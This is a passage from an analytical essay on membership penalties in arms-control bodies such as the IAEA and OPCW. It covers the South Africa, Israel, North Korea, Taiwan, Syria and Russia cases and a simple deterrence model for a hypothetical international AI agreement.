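The Chemical Weapons Convention puts membership and inspections in the same treaty. Every state that joins the convention automatically becomes a member of the OPCW, and Article VIII forbids the other members from expelling it. But if a state breaks the rules and misses a deadline for correcting the violation, Article XII lets the OPCW's annual conference restrict or suspend its rights. To end its duty to accept inspections, a state has to leave the convention, which means publicly withdrawing its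 promise not to have chemical weapons. Leaving the IAEA is less embarrassing, because a government can still say it is keeping its promises under the NPT after it leaves.

### South Africa and the sites nobody inspected

South Africa held a seat on the IAEA's Board from the agency's early days as the most advanced nuclear country in Africa. In 1977 the Board gave the seat to Egypt. On 5 December 1979 the General Conference, meeting in New Delhi, excluded the South African delegation by rejecting its credentials. The vote was 49 to 24, with 9 abstentions, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eleventh Plenary Meeting* (1980).

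Apartheid was the main complaint, but Nigeria's delegate, who led the challenge, also condemned South Africa's efforts to produce nuclear weapons, according to a report by an IAEA committee.

Before the vote, the agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, reminded members what access its inspectors had in South Africa. They had covered the country's only operating reactor since June 1965, and a 1976 agreement would extend their inspections to two power reactors that were due to open. The agency had also begun talks about a planned commercial enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the concentration of uranium-235, which can fuel a reactor or, at higher concentrations, a bomb. The talks did not cover a smaller pilot plant that was already running.

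The American delegate argued that rejecting South Africa's credentials would make it harder to persuade the country to accept more inspections. Pakistan's delegate had said earlier in the debate that treating South Africa more gently than other bodies did, so that it would keep to its obligations, would amount to "acquiescence in blackmail". Any body that punishes a state it also inspects will face this disagreement. If members always put access first, a state can avoid any penalty by threatening to keep inspectors out.

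South Africa stayed in the IAEA after its demotion, and inspectors kept visiting its research reactor. They also began inspecting its two power reactors when these opened in 1984 and 1985, so the agency inspected more sites after the demotion than before.

But the pilot plant was making highly enriched uranium for bombs, and no inspector went inside. South Africa's limited agreements gave inspectors no right to visit. By the end of the 1980s the country had six nuclear weapons, which did not breach the NPT because South Africa had not joined it.

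The demotion did not cause South Africa's weapons programme. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives several estimates of when the programme began, including 1973 in an American intelligence report and 1974 in President F. W. de Klerk's account. South Africa lost its Board seat after both dates.

It is harder to say whether the demotion kept the agency out of the commercial enrichment plant, which stayed outside safeguards until 1991. South Africa's delegate warned in 1979 that the vote might prevent his country from cooperating, and resentment may have contributed to the delay. But the government was secretly making bomb material, so it had a strong reason to keep inspectors away from its enrichment technology regardless of the vote.

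### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's programme

De Klerk ordered the weapons dismantled after he became president in 1989. The war in Angola was ending, Cuban troops were leaving the region, and he wanted to end South Africa's isolation. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 September, according to *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, an article by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked on the inspections as officials. Four days later the General Conference asked the agency to check that South Africa had declared everything.

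The agency sent a team in November. To check a declaration of this kind, inspectors need to know how much uranium went into the enrichment plants, how much came out at each level of enrichment, and how much remained in the waste. If the amounts do not match, some material may be missing. Von Baeckmann and colleagues described working through old operating and accounting records and visiting plants that had already closed. This required a great deal of help from South African officials.

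Even then the government did not tell the inspectors everything. The Belfer Center notes that South Africa did not mention its former weapons programme in the inventory it submitted in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme only on 24 March 1993, some twenty months after South Africa joined the NPT. The agency added weapons specialists to its team, interviewed people who had worked on the programme, and watched South Africa fill its test shafts in the Kalahari desert. It found no sign that the government had held back any weapons material.

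South Africa gave the inspectors all this access before it recovered its Board seat. De Klerk may have wanted to restore the country's normal standing in the agency, but that can only have been a small part of what he hoped to gain, which included the end of economic sanctions.

The same could happen to an AI inspectorate that had the right to inspect only declared data centres. A demoted state could allow every existing inspection to continue while carrying out forbidden training runs in an undeclared building.

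### Israel and the American walkout

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. The General Conference cut off the agency's technical assistance to Israel that September. A year later some members wanted to suspend Israel's rights altogether, but the conference rejected the proposal.

On 24 September, the last afternoon of the 1982 session, Iraq tried another route, proposing that the conference approve every delegation's credentials except Israel's. The vote was 40 to 40, with 6 abstentions, and the President announced that the proposal had failed. Madagascar's delegate then said that he had been in the room and wanted to vote in favour.

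The agency's legal director advised that the late vote should count, because a state should not lose its right to vote over a procedural defect. The United States objected that the result had already been announced. The President accepted the late vote, and the conference upheld that decision by 40 votes to 37 after an American appeal. It then adopted the amended resolution, which left out Israel's credentials, by 41 to 39, with 5 abstentions. The IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) describes the British, American and Italian delegations walking out in protest.

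Since the session was closing that day, Israel lost only a few hours of participation, and it stayed in the agency. Inspectors kept visiting a small research reactor at Soreq, which the United States had supplied on condition that Israel accept safeguards there. They had no access to the reactor at Dimona, the centre of Israel's suspected weapons programme, either before or after the vote.

The agency itself suffered more. The United States, which paid about a quarter of the agency's budget, stopped taking part in its work and withheld money. A quarrel over the last hours of one conference thus put funding for inspections worldwide at risk for about five months. The United States returned in early 1983, after the Director General confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

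The size of the majority probably made a difference. In 1979, just over two thirds of the states that voted for or against wanted South Africa out. The United States opposed them but kept working with the agency. In 1982, Israel's opponents had barely half, and only because the President accepted a disputed vote. The United States could easily argue that these states had used credentials to get round the two-thirds majority required for a suspension. But Israel was also a close American ally, so Washington might have walked out even if the majority had been larger.

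### North Korea leaves the IAEA

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, and its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. Within months, IAEA inspectors found that samples from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon did not match its declaration, which suggested that it had made more plutonium than it admitted. The IAEA asked to inspect two further sites in February 1993. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

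In May 1994 North Korea began removing the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors select and set aside rods to measure. Those measurements, together with each rod's position in the reactor, could have shown how long the fuel had been there and whether North Korea had secretly replaced an earlier load. By early June the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, had told the Security Council that the opportunity was lost.

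On 10 June the IAEA's Board suspended all the agency's technical assistance to North Korea except medical projects. On 13 June North Korea announced that it was leaving the agency and would no longer allow the inspections it had been accepting.

North Korea and the IAEA disagreed about whether North Korea still had to admit inspectors after it left the agency. North Korea claimed a special status under the NPT because it had only suspended its withdrawal from the treaty. It said it had been letting inspectors in as a concession and could stop at any time. The IAEA answered that the 1992 safeguards agreement would remain in force as long as North Korea belonged to the NPT, whether or not it belonged to the agency. The IAEA had the better legal case, since the agreement's terms tied it to the NPT and did not mention a special status.

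The inspectors stayed at Yongbyon because of a bargain, regardless of what the agreement required. Former US President Jimmy Carter travelled to Pyongyang that week, and Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, told him that the inspectors could stay. In October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen plants until North Korea expelled them in December 2002.

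The inspectors' access in North Korea was narrower than the safeguards agreement required. They could confirm that the reactor was off, but they could not investigate how much plutonium the country had already made. The Agreed Framework postponed that work until the new reactors were well advanced, and those reactors were never finished.

North Korea left soon after losing the assistance, and the Board's decision probably determined the timing and gave it a pretext. But fifteen months earlier, before the Board had taken anything away from it, North Korea had already announced that it would leave the NPT. It had also destroyed the most important evidence before 10 June. The United States was seeking UN sanctions at the time, which would have hurt North Korea far more than losing some technical projects. Without the Board's decision, North Korea might have remained a member, but there is little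 reason to think that it would have shown inspectors anything more.

North Korea has never rejoined the IAEA. In January 2003 it announced its final withdrawal from the NPT, which it says also ended its safeguards agreement.

Much of the evidence under an AI agreement would be easier to destroy than the evidence in the fuel rods. A government can delete the records of a training run in an afternoon. If members spend weeks debating a penalty before they secure the records, inspectors may keep their access but have nothing left to examine.

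### Taiwan's inspections without membership

When the Assembly gave China's seat to the People's Republic in October 1971, Taiwan was running a nuclear programme under IAEA safeguards. The agency's Board followed the Assembly on 9 December and recognised the People's Republic as the only government entitled to represent China. Taiwan lost its delegates and its vote at the agency. The case is a good test of whether inspections can continue without membership, although it was not a punishment, since Taiwan had not broken the nuclear rules.

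Inspections in Taiwan did not stop, because their legal basis was already in place. Taiwan had had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1969, and on 6 December 1971, three days before the Board's decision, it signed another with the agency and the United States. The IAEA still applies both agreements and describes its relations with the authorities in Taiwan as non-governmental. Beijing has been able to accept this arrangement because inspecting Taiwan's reactors does not imply that Taiwan is a state.

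The signatures would have had much less effect without the United States. It supplied Taiwan with reactors and fuel and was its main protector against China, so Taiwan could not risk turning the inspectors away. In the 1970s American officials also made Taiwan give up work on extracting plutonium, which it could have used in a bomb.

Taiwan nonetheless continued secret weapons research while inspectors were visiting. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing for the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington then forced Taiwan to shut down the research reactor best suited to making plutonium. Inspections had made it harder for Taiwan to divert material, but an informer exposed the programme and a foreign government stopped it.

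Inspectors can therefore keep their access to a state that has lost all its standing if that access rests on a separate agreement and an outside power is able and willing to enforce it. For AI, that power could be a country that supplies the state's advanced chips. But few states depend on another as heavily as Taiwan depended on the United States, and the leading AI powers certainly do not.

### Syria loses its vote, 2021 to 2024

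Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, during its civil war and under threat of American air strikes. It gave up its declared stockpile, and the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had listed. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and chemical attacks continued. In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

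In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, its smaller governing body, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare its remaining chemical weapons and resolve the gaps. Syria did none of this. On 21 April 2021 the annual conference voted to suspend some of Syria's rights, by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. Russia, China and Iran voted against. The Associated Press, in a report published by Newsday, called this the first such sanction against an OPCW member.

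The OPCW's decision, *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), barred Syria from voting in the conference or the Council, standing for election to the Council, or holding office in any OPCW body. The suspension was "without prejudice" to Syria's obligations, so Syria still had to declare weapons and admit inspectors. Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria could also still attend meetings and submit documents. Separately, a 2013 Security Council resolution required Syria to give OPCW staff immediate and unfettered access, and this requirement would have continued to bind Syria even if it had left the convention.

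Syria stayed in the OPCW, but it soon made the inspectors' work harder. From 30 April 2021, nine days after the vote, the OPCW tried and failed to arrange the next round of consultations between Syria and the team checking its declaration. Syria at first did not answer, then repeatedly refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert. It would not meet the team even in Beirut unless he stayed away. In June 2022 the two sides were exchanging letters instead of meeting, according to an OPCW report in the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 June 2022 from the Secretary-General* (2022).

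Evidence also disappeared. In July 2021 Syria reported that an attack on a military site had destroyed two chlorine cylinders connected with the deadly 2018 chemical attack on Douma. Inspectors had last seen them in November 2020, 60 kilometres away. The OPCW asked who had moved them and why, and three years later it was still waiting for a reply.

Syria kept sending its monthly reports while the consultations were paused, and inspectors visited a military research centre at Barzah in September 2022. The consultations eventually resumed. In May 2024, with Syria still unable to vote, a team went to Damascus, visited three declared sites, took eight samples and interviewed three people, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024). The OPCW still could not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete.

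The timing makes it plausible that Syria stopped the consultations in retaliation for losing its vote. But it had done much the same between June 2016 and April 2019, when it had all its rights and the two sides also had to communicate by letter. Before it lost its vote, it had also refused to cooperate with the investigators of the Ltamenah attacks. At most, the demotion seems to have led Syria to obstruct the OPCW again.

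Losing its voting rights did not make Syria comply either. In November 2023 the conference found that Syria still possessed undeclared weapons and, on a proposal by 48 countries, agreed on further measures, including restrictions on the transfer of chemicals to Syria (OPCW, 2023). L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the earlier loss of rights largely symbolic. A government willing to use sarin was unlikely to comply just to regain its vote, since it would usually have been outvoted anyway.

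### Syria after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities inherited the convention's duties and the suspension, but they cooperated far more with inspectors than Assad's government had. OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 places, collected 19 samples and interviewed former chemical weapons experts, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The new government also handed over 37 boxes of documents.

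That month the teams found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets. The OPCW believes that more than 100 undeclared places may have been part of the programme, compared with the 26 that Syria had declared. Inspectors had suspected for over a decade that the old declaration was false, but they could not tell how much was missing until Syria had a government that wanted them to look.

Some difficulties remained despite political will. Worsening security in the region forced OPCW staff to leave Syria for several weeks in spring 2026, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the authorities could account for them.

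All these visits took place while Syria was still demoted. Its ambassador told the OPCW conference in November 2025 that Damascus wanted its full rights back, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*, so the suspension may have given the new government an extra reason to cooperate. But the government also wanted an end to economic sanctions and a clear break with Assad, and it had no reason to protect his secrets. It would probably have opened the sites even if Syria had never lost its vote.

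Under the 2021 decision, Syria would recover its rights only after the Director-General reported that it had completed all three measures demanded in 2020. Syria was still far from meeting that condition, since 19 of the 26 problems with its declaration remained open in June 2026. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the conference instead let the Executive Council restore the rights based on whatever progress Syria had made, and added that this set no precedent.

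The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal with 67 sponsors. According to DW, it cited a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall. Syria can vote again, and its inspection duties have not changed. In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported.

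### Comparing access before and after demotion

The two big openings to inspectors, in South Africa in 1991 and Syria in 2025, came after a change of leadership and before the state recovered its rights. There is little sign in either case that the penalty had persuaded the previous leaders to show inspectors what they were hiding, but it did not stop their successors from cooperating. Because both states were still members with known duties, inspectors could start work without first negotiating a new relationship.

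The losses are also hard to attribute to demotion. Syria's refusal to hold consultations is the most likely example, and North Korea's exit is the most serious, but both governments had blocked inspectors before they lost any rights. South Africa and Israel lost standing without restricting any inspection they had already accepted. However, inspectors in those countries were not visiting the sites where the weapons work took place, so neither government had much to gain by expelling them. A state hiding a violation at an inspected site would have a stronger motive to expel inspectors, and North Korea is the closest of these cases to that situation.

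| Case | What it lost | Inspection duties that remained | What inspectors obtained afterwards | Did it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, IAEA, 1977 and 1979 | Board seat, then its place at the General Conference | Limited agreements for particular reactors | Continued visits and two more reactors, but no access to the weapons sites; full access from 1991 | No |
| Israel, IAEA, 1981 and 1982 | Technical assistance, then the last hours of one conference | A limited agreement for the Soreq reactor | The same access as before, with none to Dimona | No, but the United States stayed away for about five months |
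| North Korea, IAEA, 1994 | Technical assistance, except medical projects | A comprehensive agreement, which North Korea disputed | A watch on frozen plants until 2002, under a separate bargain | Yes, within three days |
| Taiwan, IAEA, 1971 | All representation and its vote | Agreements of 1969 and 1971 | Continued inspections, with American backing | It lost its place but kept the agreements |
| Syria, OPCW, 2021 to 2026 | Its vote, eligibility for the Council and the right to hold office | All duties under the convention and a Security Council resolution | Obstruction, then limited visits; wide access after Assad fell | No |

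## Setting a penalty that hurts without driving the state out

Syria stayed in the OPCW without a vote and kept hiding weapons. North Korea left the IAEA three days after losing some technical projects. To avoid both results, the members of an AI agreement would need a penalty that outweighs what a state gains by cheating but still leaves it better off inside the agreement than outside. Simple arithmetic shows when such a penalty exists.

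### The two conditions

Seven quantities matter:

- B is what membership is worth to the state each year.
- s is the share of B that demotion takes away.
- c is the yearly cost of keeping the rules and admitting inspectors, which the state pays whether or not it is demoted.
- O is the yearly value of being outside the agreement.
- G is what the state gains from a breach.
- p is the chance that the other members catch the breach and demote the state for it.
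- T is the number of years the demotion lasts.

A demoted state keeps (1 − s)B and still pays c. It stays if what remains is worth at least as much as leaving:

(1 − s)B − c ≥ O

A state that is thinking of breaking the rules risks losing sB a year for T years, with probability p. It is deterred if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

p × s × B × T ≥ G

The condition for staying puts a ceiling on s, and the condition for deterrence puts a floor under it.

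Suppose that Karsia, the invented country of earlier sections, has joined an AI agreement. Using invented figures, say that membership is worth 100 a year to Karsia, that it loses 20 a year by complying, and that being outside the agreement would be worth 30 a year. Karsia must keep at least 50 of its 100 to want to stay, so the other members can remove at most half (s = 0.5). A forbidden training run would gain it 60. The chance of detection and demotion is 0.6, and demotion lasts four years. If demotion removed all the benefits of membership, Karsia's expected loss would be 0.6 × 100 × 4 = 240. Removing a quarter of them makes the expected loss 60, which cancels the gain. Any share between 0.25 and 0.5 therefore deters Karsia and keeps it inside.

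If the training run is worth 180 instead, the floor rises to 0.75, which is above the ceiling, so no penalty can both deter the breach and keep Karsia in. The members would also gain little by meeting the floor anyway and accepting the risk that Karsia leaves. Full membership is worth 80 a year to Karsia (100 − 20) and being outside is worth 30, so Karsia can limit its loss to 50 a year by leaving. Its expected loss over four years is then at most 0.6 × 4 × 50 = 120, which is too little to deter a breach worth 180, unless leaving would shut it out for longer than the demotion would have lasted. In general, the largest gain that a demotion can deter without driving the state out is p × T × (B − c − O).

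Better detection, a longer demotion or a cost for leaving can reopen the range:

| Situation | Floor for s | Ceiling for s | Does any penalty do both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach worth 60 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Breach worth 180 | 0.75 | 0.5 | No |
| Worth 180, and p rises from 0.6 to 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.5 | Yes, barely |
| Worth 180, and demotion lasts eight years | 0.375 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Worth 180, and leaving costs 30 a year, so O falls to 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | Yes, barely |

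A leader who expects to be in office for three more years may not care what happens in year eight, so a longer demotion may add little deterrence, although it looks like the easiest remedy. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a precedent for penalizing states that leave. It bans its parties from trading in those chemicals with countries outside it. Lighter inspections would also raise the ceiling by reducing c, but they would probably reduce the chance of detection.

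Being outside the agreement is worth more to a state that has just broken the rules, because there it can carry on without inspectors. If continuing its training runs were worth another 25 a year to Karsia, O would rise to 55 and the ceiling would fall to 0.25. The members would then have no margin for error even for the smaller breach. An estimate of O made while a state is complying will therefore be too low when the members need it.

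### What the arithmetic leaves out

The condition for staying applies to each year of demotion separately, but a government may accept a few bad years if it expects its rights back. Suppose the members take away three quarters of Karsia's benefits, enough to deter the larger breach. Karsia then gets 5 a year instead of the 30 it would have outside, so it loses 100 over the four years compared with leaving. Once restored, it gets 50 a year more than it would outside and recovers the loss in two years. A government that looks more than six years ahead, and trusts the others to restore its rights, would stay if it could not leave and rejoin later. Hope of restoration can therefore widen the range of workable penalties considerably, but only if the members have a record of keeping their word.

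Pride, however, can push a government to leave. *The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) describes governments that left before they were suspended. Greece's military junta quit the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, in 1969 before the other members could vote on suspending it. Greece returned in 1974 after the junta fell. The Maldives left the Commonwealth in 2016 after a warning that it faced suspension. Both governments could present leaving as their own choice.

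Leaders may also gain at home from a quarrel with an international body. When southern African governments pressed Robert Mugabe to postpone Zimbabwe's election in 2013, he told a campaign rally that Zimbabwe could leave their regional organisation. A leader who can campaign against a penalty may benefit even if the country loses, whereas the model includes only the harm to the state.

The model also leaves out what the other members lose. In 2018 President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that he withdrew the threat after obtaining lower costs for the United States. Departures by powerful states can also lead other states to leave. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and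 eight other countries had followed by 2017. Members who fear such retaliation may decide not to punish a violation, which lowers p before the state has done anything wrong.

If several states are punished, they can also make leaving more attractive for each other. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger were suspended from African regional organisations after military coups, then formed their own alliance and left the West African bloc ECOWAS.

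### How much suspension costs a state

The best statistical evidence on the effects of suspension comes from a 2024 draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. They analyzed only suspensions for democratic backsliding, which includes coups, seriously flawed elections and human rights abuses. These suspensions make up more than half of the cases in their data.

They measured the damage to a state's reputation with a commercial index of political risk, using ratings from 1984 to 2017. The index runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a safer country. A coup frightens investors whether or not anyone suspends the country, so to isolate the effect of suspension, they compared each country with itself over time and controlled for its previous risk score, its economy, wars and the backsliding itself. As a check, they ran a two-stage model that first estimates which countries are likely to break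 the rules and then what suspension adds among those that do.

Suspension was associated with a risk score 2.7 points lower, about 18% of a standard deviation. A narrower score for the safety of investments fell by 0.28 points on a 12-point scale, but that drop was no longer statistically significant in the two-stage model. These effects are modest. Poorer countries lost reputation, but there was no evidence that richer ones did. When the data were split by regime type, only regimes between democracy and autocracy showed a significant loss, although the draft's abstract also lists democracies among the states that suffer most.

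Suspended states were also more likely to face sanctions later from the UN Security Council, regional bodies or individual countries. In April 2012, for example, three organisations suspended Guinea-Bissau after a coup, and the Council imposed sanctions in May. A demotion may therefore lead to penalties beyond the loss of rights, although in a case like Guinea-Bissau's the coup could have led to both the suspensions and the sanctions.

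Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no improvement in democracy, no earlier elections and no reduction in civil war when states were suspended. Human rights were worse during suspensions, but the researchers think the countries' existing decline is a more likely cause than the penalty.

All these estimates are best treated as associations. The measure of backsliding records only whether a serious violation happened, so a bloodless coup and a massacre count the same. Organisations are probably more likely to suspend a country after a massacre, and a massacre also alarms investors more, so some of the 2.7 points may come from that difference in severity.

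The study also provides very little evidence about deterrence. If a government considered a coup or a rigged election but decided against it for fear of suspension, the data do not count that as a success. The finding that suspension does not reform governments comes from governments that the threat of suspension had already failed to deter. In an AI agreement, the penalty's bigger effect could be on governments that never break the rules, but nobody has measured that effect.

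### How likely the penalty is

A severe penalty does not deter states that do not expect to suffer it. *With or Without You* (Steininger 2021), a study of human rights organisations, cites a count by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas in which international bodies imposed sanctions for breaches of fundamental values in only one of 19 possible instances. *Who Is Punished?* (Donno 2010) found great variation in whether regional organisations respond to violations of democratic norms, even in democratic regions.

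If the members of the AI agreement were equally reluctant to demote a state, but their inspectors detected every breach, the chance that Karsia would be both caught and demoted would be one in nineteen, or about 0.05. Deterring even the smaller breach would require taking away almost three times the full value of membership, so the penalty would not deter anyone.

Making demotion more certain might deter violations more than making it harsher. Steininger points out that most organisations have no mandatory or automatic procedure for starting sanctions, so states have to agree even to discuss them. High voting thresholds then let a minority block the decision. But lower thresholds can lead a state to walk out over a narrow vote, as the United States did in 1982 when a tiny majority at the IAEA rejected Israel's credentials.

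### How often states leave, and what leaving costs

States rarely leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, in a dataset of 198 countries and 534 organisations. They estimate that states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. About half of the states that left an organisation later rejoined it.

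Regional bodies may be more fragile. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats to leave them since 1945 and more than 50 departures. A state can leave without threatening to, so these figures do not show how often states carry out their threats, but they are a reason for caution about applying the 90% figure everywhere.

Countries are not more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, which is encouraging for anyone drafting a penalty. But this finding comes from comparing whole organisations, and most members of a strict organisation are never punished, so it cannot show how a state reacts in the month after it loses its rights. States that dislike strict rules may also never have joined.

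States are also more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members. Declining states are more likely to leave too, because they expect to have less leverage later, while rising states have more reason to wait. A country that leads in AI but sees its rivals catching up might therefore be more willing to leave over a penalty than one that expects to lead in five years.

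Leaving also has disadvantages, which lower O. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) associates withdrawal with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other countries become less likely to sign treaties with a state that has left, and that state is less likely to win an elected seat on the Security Council. The loss of election chances would not affect the United States or China, which have permanent seats.

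States that left economic organisations suffered only limited material losses on average. That average would be a poor guide to what a state could lose by leaving an AI agreement. Governments tend to leave when they have little to lose or can get the same benefits elsewhere, and those that would have suffered badly are still members.

Taking away a state's vote could itself encourage it to leave. In a summary of their book *Exit from International Organizations*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue that states usually try to change an organisation from inside, by debating, bargaining and voting, and often leave when this fails. A state that has lost its vote and its right to speak has fewer ways to object from inside.

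All these patterns come from data that end in 2022. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* interview (2026), the two researchers said future departures might differ, at a time when the Trump administration was quickly abandoning international agreements.

### The case against membership penalties

The best-known case against penalties of this kind is in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the Air Force. They argued that states generally keep their treaties because governments sign agreements that serve their interests, find it inefficient to reconsider each obligation every time it comes up, and feel some duty to obey rules they have accepted.

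When a state does break a treaty, the Chayeses usually blamed unclear wording, a lack of money or skills, or the time it takes to put promises into practice. Punishment does not fix any of these problems. Treaties rarely authorise sanctions, members rarely impose those that are authorised, and the sanctions they do impose probably fail. Sanctions are also expensive for the states that impose them and usually need a great power to lead them. Enforcement is therefore uneven, which makes the rules look unfair.

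The Chayeses also wrote, in a passage that Steininger quotes, that even a successful attempt to impose membership sanctions "turns into a major issue", disrupts the organisation's work and leaves both supporters and opponents resentful. The disputes over South Africa and Israel support their claim about disruption. The Chayeses preferred to manage compliance by asking the state to explain itself, discussing the problem and persuading it to change.

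The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance proves less than it seems to, because many treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. The more a treaty requires governments to give up, the more they gain by cheating, and the stronger the enforcement has to be. In the model's terms, the Chayeses were right about agreements where G is small. A limit on AI development would require governments to forgo something they might consider decisive for their security, so compliance would be much harder to secure.

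Their explanations of why states break treaties also fit some violations better than others. They fit a country that needs help because it has too few technical staff to file its declaration on time, but they fit less well when a government understands the rules and builds a secret data centre anyway. The OPCW spent years before 2021 asking Syria to explain the gaps in its declaration, and Syria used the discussions to delay.

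Organisations also have more legal powers than the Chayeses' general argument suggests. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 37% of international organisations have a suspension clause, and some have suspended members without one. Buscemi found several such suspensions after Russia invaded Ukraine, including one by a marine science council whose founding treaty allows it to remove rights only for unpaid dues. But she also found their legality doubtful, and a state that wants to leave can use that doubt as a justification.

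Defenders of membership penalties also point out that a sanction can deter like-minded states and protect the organisation's work even if the punished state does not change, as Steininger explains. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call this kind of enforcement "outcasting", in which the other members deny a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and do not have to use force.

An AI agreement could use the two approaches for different violations. Managing compliance makes sense for late declarations and for honest disagreements about what counts as a forbidden training run. The Chayeses gave little reason to expect persuasion to stop a government that cheats deliberately because it expects a large gain.

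### Russia and the Human Rights Council

The UN General Assembly elects the 47 members of the Human Rights Council for three-year terms. A two-thirds majority of the Assembly, not counting abstentions, can suspend a member that commits gross and systematic violations of human rights. On 7 April 2022, six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Assembly suspended Russia by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Russia announced the same day that it was leaving the Council.

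The model predicts Russia's departure. The suspension took away all of Russia's rights in the Council (s = 1), so its only reason to stay was the possibility of restoration, and its term was due to end in December 2023 anyway. Russia lost very little more by leaving, since any UN member outside the Council can attend as an observer and speak. Leaving also let the government save face, as Buscemi found with Russia's other departures that year.

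In the UN as a whole, however, the same vote was a very small demotion. Russia lost one elected seat but kept its membership, its Assembly vote and its Security Council veto, and it did not leave the UN. A penalty can amount to expulsion from a small body but hardly matter in the larger organisation. If states could leave an AI agreement's inspection body without leaving the agreement, a state might give up that body and keep everything else.

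Russia stood for election to the Council again in October 2023 and lost, with 83 votes against 160 for Bulgaria and 123 for Albania. It evidently wanted to be a member, but not enough to wait through a suspension with no fixed end.

The suspension had no visible effect on the war. Russia's government valued what it hoped to gain in Ukraine far more than a seat in Geneva, so the penalty fell far short of the condition for deterrence. It could not have been very predictable either. In March 2022, 141 states voted to condemn the invasion, but only 93 voted to suspend Russia five weeks later. A government that estimated p from the number of states that disapproved of its conduct would have put it too high.

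Russia's choices elsewhere in 2022 are a useful comparison because the government and the war were the same. The Council of Europe suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February. Russia gave notice on 15 March that it was leaving, one day before the other members expelled it. Membership had become a burden for President Putin's government because Russians could sue it in the European Court of Human Rights and filed more cases there than the citizens of any other country.

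Russian officials also discussed leaving the World Trade Organization (WTO) that May, after the United States, the European Union and others had withdrawn the normal tariff treatment that WTO members give each other. Russia had lost a valuable benefit of membership in its dealings with those countries, but it stayed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute this to the benefits it kept, including a voice in trade rules, a dispute settlement system in which it was very active, and trade with the rest of the membership. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a demotion that hurts a state without driving it out, although individual governments imposed the penalty and the WTO never suspended Russia.

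### What a vote is worth to a powerful state

Each state has one of 193 votes in the General Assembly, and most of the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. A powerful state can also influence how others vote through aid, trade and security guarantees, so losing its own vote reduces its influence less than it would a small state's. The American payment of 2026 suggests that Washington puts some value on its vote, but it had other reasons to pay.

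Votes matter to a great power when they let it block a decision or direct money, as the United States' choice of which organisations to stay in shows. In January 2026 it announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, most of them smaller ones where it had less influence. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the list did not include the UN, where the United States has a veto in the Security Council, or the World Bank, where it has the largest share of the votes and great influence over the choice of president.

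An ordinary vote in an AI body would probably be worth little by comparison. Suppose Karsia were a great power and its vote made up 5 of the 100 it gets from membership each year. With a four-year loss of the vote as the penalty, it would expect to lose 12 (0.6 × 5 × 4), a fifth of what it gains from the smaller breach. The members would have to take the vote away for twenty years to deter that breach, and few governments plan that far ahead.

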